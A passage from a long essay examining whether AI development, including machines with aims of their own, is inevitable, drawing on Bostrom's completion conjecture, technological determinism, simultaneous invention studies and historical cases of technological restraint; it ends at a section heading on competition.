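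Hardly anyone can literally mean that AI is inevitable under all conditions, since a large enough asteroid impact would end AI research. People who call a technology inevitable make some assumptions, usually that civilisation will survive and that governments will behave roughly as they do now. If they assume too much, the claim becomes empty. For example, someone who assumes that no government will ban a machine has already assumed that no ban will stop it, which is the point in dispute.

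Whether prevention demands too great a sacrifice depends partly on what people would be preventing. Voters might refuse to give up a profitable industry to avoid some hidden invoices, but accept far greater losses to avoid extinction. It also depends on the technology. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews many attempted bans and finds that none was completely effective, but that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

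The most capable AI has features of both groups. Companies can't easily hide the data centres where they train the largest models, but many companies and states want those models. If someone learned to train an equally capable system on a laptop, preventing its development would become much harder. Sandberg thinks people were lucky that nuclear weapons require rare materials that are costly to refine, and nothing guarantees the same luck with other technologies.

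### The completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom states the conditional sense in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as his Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

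On this view, research priorities affect when people acquire a capability, but not whether they do. Suppose nobody will pay for research into machines that can smell. Chemists would still improve their sensors and programmers their pattern recognition for other purposes, until a student could assemble such a machine in a weekend. Bostrom expects people to acquire neglected capabilities this way, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route take very little effort.

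He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even unlimited effort would never achieve it. Or people might continue doing science in general but never develop the only technology that provides some capability, even though they could. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect scientific and technological development to stop.

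Sandberg points out that people can't build everything, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while resources and time are finite. He finds this objection uninteresting. For him, the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could acquire any significant capability that it, or some small group within it, needed or wanted. This revision is sensible, but it partly shifts the prediction from what people will have to what they could have.

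The conjecture gives some reason to expect that people will become fully able to run a shop without staff, but an agent that only ever pursues its owner's profit would be enough for that. Making a machine with its own aims may also count as an important basic capability, in which case people would learn how to make one. But Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it, and the follow-through premise requires that they will.

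These qualifications are easy to lose. One version of the *Technological completion conjecture* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, omits "important basic" and refers to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A claim about broad abilities, such as flight, then sounds like a claim about every device anyone could imagine. A reader who also forgets the condition that development continues ends up with the unconditional sense of "inevitable", without any new argument for it.

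Drago notices that Barnett and colleagues change their claim within a single essay. They begin by saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place. Later they claim only that people can't forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use. The later claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support their conclusion that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it, because delay and regulation are choices too. Drago also complains that the later claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up didn't have a decisive advantage. To avoid this, they would have to specify beforehand which technologies qualify.

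### Given enough time

A defender of inevitability may fall back on patience and say that, given enough time, someone will build the machine. This argument has a real strength, because prevention has to succeed every year while the builders need to succeed only once. How much follows depends on the chance in each year. Let *p*ₜ be the chance that someone builds it in year *t*, given that nobody has done so before. The chance that someone has built it by the end of year *T* is

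1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_*T*)

To use hypothetical figures, if the chance were a constant 2% a year, the formula would give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, over a century. At a constant 0.1% a year, it would give about 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. Someone who believes there is "some chance every year" therefore needs to estimate that chance before drawing conclusions about this century.

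The yearly chance may also shrink. If it starts at 2% and declines steadily, halving every ten years, the chance that anyone builds the machine is about 26%, even over unlimited time. Nearly all of that chance comes from the first hundred years.

If no single year makes the event certain, it is certain over unlimited time only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. They can do this while shrinking, if they shrink slowly enough. Suppose the chance is 2% in the first year, half of 2% in the second, a third of 2% in the third, and so on. The sum is infinite, so somebody eventually builds the machine, but it takes about 600 trillion years to reach even odds, which is too long to matter to anyone making plans.

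Cheaper computers, a better understanding of minds and more builders would all raise the yearly chance. Sandberg observes that large groups of people always contain some outliers. If 20 laboratories each had an independent 0.1% chance of building the machine in a given year, the combined chance would be about 2%. But the laboratories' chances aren't independent, because an enforced treaty, a frightening accident or widespread satisfaction with AI that has no goals could lower all 20 at once. Holding the chance constant assumes that nothing people learn or decide while they wait will change it much, which is a large part of what the follow-through premise was supposed to establish.

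### Whether technology follows its own course

People who expect that the chance will stay high often rely on technological determinism, a family of views in which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, largely regardless of what people choose. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a naive version, in which technology develops entirely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society without any other influence.

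The French sociologist Jacques Ellul developed a more sophisticated version in the 1950s. By "technique" he meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in offices and advertising as well as factories. He thought that once people can measure which method is most efficient, they adopt it without really choosing. Winner, an American political theorist, examined this idea in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*. He was especially interested in how people adapt their ends to the technical means they already have. For example, a city that has built a motorway may start planning its suburbs around it.

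"Autonomous technology" in this sense is different from an autonomous machine. Ellul was describing a society that can't control its own methods, whether or not any of them has a will. The AI industry could be out of anyone's control even if it made only simple tools such as calculators.

The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder determinism in 1967. He thought technologies arrive in a rough order because each depends on earlier knowledge and skills, so no society could have reached nuclear power before electricity. He also thought machines influence how societies organise work. But he saw this influence as strongest after capitalism had freed technical change and before societies had developed good ways to guide it. If he was right, determinism could become less true as societies get better at guiding technical change.

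Other scholars start with the people who design and use technology. In the 1980s, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker founded an approach called the social construction of technology. Their best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s exciting, but many women and older men found it dangerous. These groups wanted different things, so engineering alone couldn't determine which design was best, and the modern bicycle looks inevitable only because its design prevailed.

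Winner describes a manufacturer who chose a less efficient technology, at least for a while. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago factory, where they made worse castings at a higher cost. But unskilled workers could operate them, and he used them to break the skilled moulders' union. He abandoned the machines three years later. A follower of Ellul could point out that the inefficient method didn't last, though by then the union was gone. Winner accepts neither extreme. He thinks that explaining technology entirely by social forces implies that technical things don't matter at all.

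He also separates the decision to adopt a technology from decisions about its design. Even after a utility company has permission to build a power line, people can still argue about its route and its towers. If the character of each technology is up to us, as Kelly says, people can make the same kind of choice about AI.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how technological systems become harder, though not impossible, to change as they grow. People can shape a young electricity network fairly easily, but as it gains investors, trained engineers, regulations and customers who depend on it, it begins to shape society in return. This makes delay a problem for anyone who wants to steer AI because, as Sandberg notes, people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

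In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one factory over ten years will find quarrels, accidents and choices. Someone who compares societies over centuries may find that those that rejected a source of wealth or military power either lost ground to those that adopted it or eventually adopted it too. Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Even if every society chooses freely, the overall pattern can be fairly predictable because competition penalises some choices.

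Dafoe's account is the most persuasive form of determinism here because it explains where the pressure comes from and when to expect it. The pressure should be weak where a technology brings little advantage or rivals don't compete strongly. The account supports the case for capable AI more than the case for AI with a will, because a country whose military AI chose its own wars would probably do worse than one whose AI followed orders.

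Even if choice matters, some futures are more likely than others. The researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, suggests asking which futures a technology makes easier or harder to reach. A bridge between two large cities changes how people live far more than a bridge to nowhere does, but neither determines what happens next.

### A determined future that people still shape

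Someone might object that if physical determinism is true, the state of the world and the laws of nature already fix whether anyone will build the machine, so building it is either inevitable or impossible. Daniel Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable. Helen Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) sets out and criticises his argument.

Dennett's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played out on a grid of cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. The starting pattern therefore determines everything that follows. Yet some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called eaters, can destroy a glider and then repair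 themselves. Enthusiasts design patterns that survive by blocking or moving away from whatever would damage them.

Dennett concludes that things can avoid harm in a deterministic world. Whatever something avoids must be avoidable, so not everything in such a world is inevitable. An obvious objection is that real avoidance means changing what was going to happen, and in a deterministic world nothing was ever going to happen except what did. Dennett answers with the example of a person who ducks a baseball. The ball was never going to hit her, because seeing it caused her to duck.

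Steward objects that when people say determinism makes everything inevitable, they mean everything that actually happens, and the collision with the baseball didn't happen. To answer them, Dennett has to show that something else could have happened instead. He can do so by considering situations slightly different from the real one, as we do when we say a golfer could have holed a short putt he missed. But if every detail stays the same, determinism still allows only one future. Steward thinks Dennett can at best reach a much weaker conclusion than he wanted.

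The weaker conclusion is enough for decisions about AI. A government considering a law wants to know what would happen with and without it. If the outcomes differ, the law affects what happens, even if physics determines whether the government passes it. Indeterminism wouldn't guarantee that people can avoid anything. In an example from Dennett that appears in course notes from Gonzaga University, nobody can dodge a lightning bolt just because nothing determined where it would strike.

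The idle argument, which Cicero discussed in the first century BC, leaves out the way outcomes depend on what people do. According to this argument, if fate has settled that a sick man will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If fate has settled that he won't, a doctor can't help him. Since one of these must be true, calling a doctor is pointless.

The mistake is in the phrase "whether or not he calls a doctor". Earlier causes may ensure that the man recovers by causing him to call a doctor who cures him. In that case, he would die without the call. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus similarly replied that some events are fated together. For example, if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent.

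The same mistake can make work on AI policy look pointless. If nobody ever builds an AI with its own aims, a campaign against building one may be the reason. Someone who argues that the campaign will fail if humanity is going to build such an AI, and is unnecessary if humanity isn't, overlooks that possibility. The same reasoning would also make working on AI pointless, since the machine would arrive or not whatever the engineers did.

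### What claims of inevitability do

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on views of history. They distinguish people who consider this transformation certain from those who consider it likely. Both groups must assume that non-biological intelligence is possible, that very long stretches of history are a good guide to the future, and that technological progress will keep accelerating.

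Predictions from long historical curves have a poor record. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams generalised from the growth of coal production to a law of accelerating progress. In 1909 he predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but thinks new technologies keep taking over, so overall progress remains exponential. His critic Theodore Modis thinks overall progress will level off too.

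Early data can't easily settle their dispute, because the beginning of an S-curve looks almost exponential. The standard S-curve is *L* × *x*/(1 + *x*), where *L* is the ceiling and *x* grows exponentially. While *x* is small, this is nearly the same as the exponential *L* × *x*. The exponential is only about 11% higher when the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, but twice as high when the S-curve reaches half. Modis's own method has failed too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92%.

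They are also wary of more modest forecasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's kind of argument and relied on surveys of experts. But Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same ideas, so the surveys may partly reflect a theory of history instead of independent judgment. The surveys' published report gives a response rate of 31%, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators. This is a good reason for caution about the surveys, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. There is also evidence about the next few years, such as METR's measurements, that doesn't rely on a theory of history.

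Nir Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, advises readers to notice who is calling AI inevitable and why, since AI companies make money from its adoption. He compares AI with smartphones, which also came to seem unavoidable until evidence of harm to teenagers led American school districts to ban them. The bans show that people can reverse a use of technology that looked permanent, but not that they can prevent a technology from existing, since the pupils presumably still had phones at home.

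Drago observes that people who believe an outcome is inevitable still work hard to bring it about, and says that someone who truly believed this wouldn't need to. Mechanize, the company Barnett and colleagues founded, is recruiting, for example. Marx thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to encourage one, and Calvin preached to people whose salvation he thought God had already decided.

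But this repeats the mistake in the idle argument. Marx could consistently believe that the revolution would come through the efforts of people like him. The founders of Mechanize could also believe that others would automate the economy without them and still want to speed it up. However, they can't consistently say that their work makes no difference. If it brings full automation forward by ten years, they are partly responsible for what happens to workers in those years and for any safety research not being ready in time.

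A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from being believed, and critics can benefit too. According to boyd, funders and editors reward bold predictions of doom, and claiming that social media will destroy democracy is as deterministic as claiming that it will connect the world. She also sees some value in overconfident plans. Researchers who studied NASA found that its scientists project their current work into a definite future, which helps them cooperate through years of uncertain funding.

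Belief in inevitability can also limit what people consider doing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* describes a way of thinking in which AI is fundamentally out of control, so the best people can do is put up "guardrails" rather than decide what should drive it. Fisher and Severini share the worry that the belief fulfils itself, because companies and states that hold it will race to be first. A bank can fail in the same way when customers who expect it to fail all withdraw their money. Each may be acting sensibly given what the others are doing, but a credible guarantee of their deposits could have saved the bank.

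## What the history of technology shows

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, the lawyer of a rival inventor, Elisha Gray, filed notice of an almost identical design. (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that the legal fight between the companies behind them cost millions of dollars before Bell's side won in 1879. This was a case of simultaneous invention, in which several people independently invent the same thing at about the same time. People who think inventions are inevitable rely on such cases because they suggest that the telephone would have arrived at around the same date without Bell.

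### Lists of simultaneous inventions

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel discovery made between 1420 and 1901. Five men each had a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently thought of the electric railway. Once people had railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

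The more broadly people describe a technology, the more inventors it has and the more inevitable it looks. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians who list 23 inventors of the incandescent light bulb before Thomas Edison. All of them may have made a wire glow, but nobody could sell a bulb that burned for only a few minutes.

(Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter, who says that the American sociologist Robert K. Merton had found about 260 cases by 1961. Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas, holding that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple and that the ones with a single discoverer need explaining. One of his reasons, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that many of the English scientist Henry Cavendish's discoveries were unknown when he died, and other people made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke reports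 another reason, which is that scientists worry so much about being first that a discovery may have only one discoverer because that person finished before any rivals did. But this worry shows only that scientists expect rivals, who may sometimes not exist.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about inevitability than people who quote him tend to be. He warned that a discovery is inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who succeeded, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem to avoid duplication, he thought, the discovery could become "anything but inevitable" for a while. He also thought genius matters, because although other scientists would eventually make a great scientist's discoveries,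 it might take a considerable number of them. So Merton thought the number of people working on a problem matters, and governments and companies can change that number.

### Whether the order of inventions is fixed

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton to support a stronger claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. They think people discover this order rather than decide it, because each invention depends on earlier ones.

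People who argue that inventions are inevitable draw half of their evidence from simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

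The other half comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, money, the number zero, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

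Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, and British and German engineers both wanted faster aircraft. Merton stressed that scientists who are far apart respond to the same social and intellectual forces. When they arrive at the same invention, it shows that their shared scientific culture was ready for it, but not that a different culture would have reached it. The Aztecs and the Spanish are a better test because their societies developed separately. But the list of similarities between them is very general and leaves out the ocean-going ships, steel and guns that only the Spanish had.

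A fixed order of inventions also doesn't guarantee that the next one will follow. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, but Europeans wore spectacles for about three centuries before the first recorded telescope.

### The inventions that nobody made

Historians who look for simultaneous inventions will find many, because rival inventors leave patents, lawsuits and angry letters. These cases don't show how common simultaneous invention is, since many other inventions may have had only one inventor, and ideas that never occurred to anyone leave no record. To learn how common it is, someone would have to start with a whole population of ideas and count how many had several inventors, one or none.

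Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this. In 1966 a researcher surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, and 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. The rate was similar in structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a shared database before publishing. More than one team had worked on 2.9% of the proteins. The rate is far lower for American patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office issued 1,329 decisions on whether two applicants had claimed the same invention, equal to about 0.02% of the 6.3 million patents from roughly the same period.

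Even if nobody else is working on an idea now, someone might still think of it later. Clancy roughly estimates that if a researcher abandons an idea, the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3% a year. At that rate, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and is the same for every idea, but Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can tell will be big.

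A simple model shows how the visible cases relate to the invisible ones. Suppose that each possible discovery attracts independent discoverers at random, *m* of them on average. The share of possible discoveries that have exactly *k* discoverers is then given by the Poisson formula:

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

If people make discoveries independently and at random, and each possible discovery has *m* discoverers on average, a share e^(−*m*) of possible discoveries is never made. If *m* is 2, 14% are never made, and about 69% of those that are made have more than one discoverer. If *m* is 0.06, 94% are never made, and only 3% of those that are made have more than one discoverer, which is close to the figures for scientific papers.

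Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiple discoveries in more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as making the same discovery if each independently displaced the same earlier paper, so that later researchers cited the new work instead of the old. Their results support Merton's view that discoveries come from their historical context and not from individual genius. But the numbers have a long tail that doesn't fit the Poisson model. One explanation would be that *m* varies enormously, from high values for famous problems to almost nothing for most others. (Displacing the same paper is a rather loose test, because two quite different inventions can make an old one obsolete.)

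For AI, *m* therefore has to be estimated separately for each kind of machine. Many well-funded laboratories are trying to build more capable systems, so if one fails, another will probably succeed. Far fewer people are trying to build a machine with aims of its own, and the number of laboratories working on capable AI is weak evidence of how soon they would succeed.

### Running history twice

*Progression of the Inevitable* admits that we could prove technology follows a fixed course only by running history again and getting the same result. Wars have come closest to that experiment by cutting scientists off from one another.

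Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to their prewar share. The titles of papers from opposing sides also became less alike every year until the war ended, which suggests the two groups were moving on to different problems. During the much longer Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. After the two sides resumed contact, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years.

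So communities that start with the same knowledge can diverge quite quickly. But the Soviet and American mathematicians diverged in what they studied, and the return of Soviet ideas doesn't seem to have transformed American mathematics. Both sides in the Cold War also built hydrogen bombs, satellites and computers, though they also spied on each other.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a middle position that fits this mixed evidence well. Clancy thinks people can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but suspects that the major ones tend to turn up eventually in some form. If that is right, anyone who believes autonomous AI is inevitable would have to show that a machine with its own aims is a major technology, like electricity, and not a design detail, like the big front wheel on early bicycles.

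### Inventions left unused or forgotten

Drago answers Barnett and colleagues with examples of societies that had what they needed for a technology but did something else. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but had no carts. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost straight, but had no wheeled vehicles. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

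The wheeled toys partly support Barnett and colleagues, because they show that people in the Americas thought of the wheel independently, though they didn't use it for transport. A defender of the fixed order could explain this by saying that wheels were less useful there, since llamas are small and the Andes are steep. If so, the efficient solution depends on local conditions, and societies in different places have less reason to end up with the same technologies.

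Drago also mentions inventions that people later lost. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, now known as the Antikythera mechanism. He says that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. He considers Roman concrete the most resilient ever made and says that people have only recently learned to recreate it. Its reputation may be partly inflated because we see only the Roman buildings that lasted. Still, both cases fit Henrich's model of how societies lose skills. Complex gearing did eventually return, as a believer in inevitability could point out, but few people making plans today would call AI inevitable if it could be delayed by fifteen centuries.

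Renewable energy is more relevant to policy because people deliberately changed its course. For a long time wind and solar power couldn't compete with coal and oil, but governments subsidised them and they are now competitive. Barnett and colleagues could argue that they would have become competitive eventually without subsidies. That is hard to know, but even if they are right, an extra thirty years of burning coal would have made a large difference to the climate.

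Drago thinks the AI industry also grew out of choices that nobody had to make. Google published its research on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with a billion dollars from donors who didn't expect a return. These choices probably led to today's models sooner, perhaps much sooner, but someone might still have built them otherwise.

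Rare events can also change the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, there might have been a nuclear war. When so much can depend on one person, small differences in events may grow over time. People who call AI inevitable usually assume that civilisation will survive, so they can set this example aside. But they still need to answer the suggestion that a few unusual inventors or officials could shift the course of a single technology for decades.

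In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of technological determinism but rejects the conclusion that choices hardly matter. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people build. Keller points out that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers far above sea level, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The route matters too. Canada, Australia and India all became independent of Britain, but Canada and Australia did so gradually, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

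### Technologies that people held back

Technological restraint means not developing or using a feasible technology despite an incentive to do so. It tests more directly than lost technologies do whether people follow through on what they can build, because a society that forgets how to make concrete hasn't chosen to stop making it.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would fall on others. The research group gathers candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, picks the promising ones and answers a standard set of questions about each. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three:

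- **Geoengineering.** Spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century.
- **Nuclear power.** Countries such as Italy banned it, and others regulated it so heavily that they built few plants.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

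AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how scientists and campaigners have blocked even small geoengineering experiments, despite the enormous possible return on a cost of perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They object partly because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments. This kind of restraint can depend on a few respected people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

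Nuclear power shows how restraint can reinforce itself. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by the same percentage. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The plants stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build them.

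The boards that review medical research can expect blame if they approve a trial that goes badly, but little credit if it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. People also bring up old scandals and accidents in public debate long after they happened. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study, and opponents of nuclear power cite Fukushima.

AI Impacts is mainly unsure whether anyone who could have acted was really tempted. Replacing coal with nuclear power gives a society cleaner air, but a power company can't charge for all of that benefit. It isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing their vaccines two months earlier. A trillion-dollar benefit to the world may therefore have been a much smaller temptation to each company or government. This limits what we can learn about AI from these cases, because AI companies expect to collect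 a good part of the value themselves.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, surveys many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

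Some of Maas's cases involve no self-control. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. For centuries, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In AI, early attention and funding went to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, which also suited the hardware of the time, and this may have delayed neural networks by decades. Such cases are evidence against the idea that inventions appear as soon as they are possible, but they don't show that people can resist a technology they want. Maas finds only a few cases in which people seem to have held back because of concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure.

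Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and mostly forget the ones that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He is probably right, but his survey has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's list, because he looked for cases of restraint and found many, but nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were in total.

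### The substitutes rule

Barnett and colleagues explain many of these cases by arguing that people can easily restrict a technology if a substitute works about as well and costs little more. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil, gas and dams. A technology with unique abilities has no such substitute, so they think people can't forgo one that also brings a decisive advantage.

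Failed attempts to control technology are weaker evidence that its development is inevitable than they seem. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and still couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism, but that shows a failure to control religion more than a failure to control printing. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Both governments were trying to contain existing technology that people could copy, which is harder than not developing it.

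The table compares five technologies that people have held back, at least in part. Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit. Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells, and scientists fear that immune systems might not recognise them.

| Technology | Incentive | Who has held back | How long | What ended or threatens the restraint | Close substitute |
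|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | A genetic copy of a person | Nearly all governments and scientists | About one generation | Cheaper methods, or a country that allows it | For having a child, yes; for a copy, no |
| Heritable gene editing | Preventing inherited disease, perhaps enhancing children | Most governments and scientists | Since the 2010s | A Chinese scientist announced the birth of edited twins in 2018 | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases |
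| Biological weapons | Mass killing at low cost | Most states, under a treaty of 1972 | About half a century | A secret Soviet programme; cheaper biotechnology | Nuclear weapons, for states that have them |
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming military power | Most states that began or considered a programme | Decades | A rival's bomb, or the loss of an ally's protection | An ally's weapons, for some states |
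| Mirror life | Research and longer-lasting drugs | Scientists who had worked towards it | Since about 2024 | Progress in building artificial cells | Mirror-image molecules made without living cells |

Nothing in the table clearly refutes the rule, partly because "substitute" can be read so broadly. Nuclear weapons are the main example Barnett and colleagues give of a technology without a substitute, yet most of the states that considered building them stopped. A defender can reply that many of those states relied on an ally's weapons, and that those weapons were a substitute. Human cloning has no substitute for someone who wants a genetic copy, but Barnett and colleagues explain that case by arguing that any competitive advantage would take decades or centuries to arrive. Because a defender can use either explanation, the rule is open to Drago's charge that it is unfalsifiable.

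The rule would be testable if we defined a close substitute in advance. Suppose an alternative counts as close only if it gives the same benefit, about as quickly, for no more than twice the cost. By that definition, ordinary vaccine trials weren't a close substitute for challenge trials during the pandemic, because the delay may have cost billions or even trillions of dollars. Cutting emissions isn't a close substitute for geoengineering either, because it can't cool the planet within months or for a few billion dollars a year. People held back both challenge trials and geoengineering, so the rule fails on this definition.

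The rule does better with a condition suggested by AI Impacts' doubt, that whoever decides must also be able to collect the gain. It then predicts that people rarely give up a technology that has no close substitute and would bring them a large, quick advantage. South Africa, which built several nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, might be a counterexample, though by then it faced less danger from abroad. The amended rule is plausible, and it improves on the original because evidence could show it to be false. It also agrees with Dafoe's account, in which competition drives technological change. But it describes a tendency, and a handful of cases can't show that restraint is impossible.

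Even if the rule were true, people could still act, because they can create substitutes. Subsidies made alternatives to coal competitive. Someone who wants to hold back a dangerous kind of AI could likewise fund the development of a safer kind that does the same work.

### How AI compares with the restrained technologies

Maas says past restraint often involved technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing during development. Restraint was also easier when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. He considers these features weak or absent in AI. Developers can sell each new model while they work on the next, and many companies and states are involved. Public aversion may be stronger now than when he wrote in 2022, if the American polls are a guide.

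The largest data centres are hard to hide, but their purpose may not be obvious. AI Impacts points out that anyone can recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, while a data centre that trains an AI may look just like one that updates a search engine. Taboos are also harder to establish once thousands of people have built careers in a field. And restraint might have to be much more complete for AI than for nuclear power. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste, but if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping most of them would not be enough.

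These comparisons concern capable AI in general. A machine with its own aims looks much more like the technologies that people have held back. It would be hard to sell, and an equally capable agent that does what its owner asks would be a close substitute. By the rule Barnett and colleagues propose, people should find it fairly easy not to build a machine with its own aims, even if they can't stop AI that replaces workers from being developed.

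That applies only to a machine someone would have to build on purpose. If unwanted aims can arise in training, pollution is a better comparison. Factory owners never wanted smoke, but to reduce it they had to change what went on in the factory. AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, among the plausible cases of restraint that it hasn't investigated. Manufacturers could replace them because chemists found other substances that did the same job. Bengio's Scientist AI, which is still unproven, is an attempt to find a similar substitute in AI.

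## Competition and the attempts to slow AI down

Companies that make capable AI compete to profit from it, and this rivalry can lead to a pace that none of them wants. If every developer would prefer to go slower but expects the others to hurry, they all hurry, and the result looks inevitable to each of them. This is probably the best support for the follow-through premise, because it doesn't depend on any human drive to be surpassed.

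### Two versions of the race

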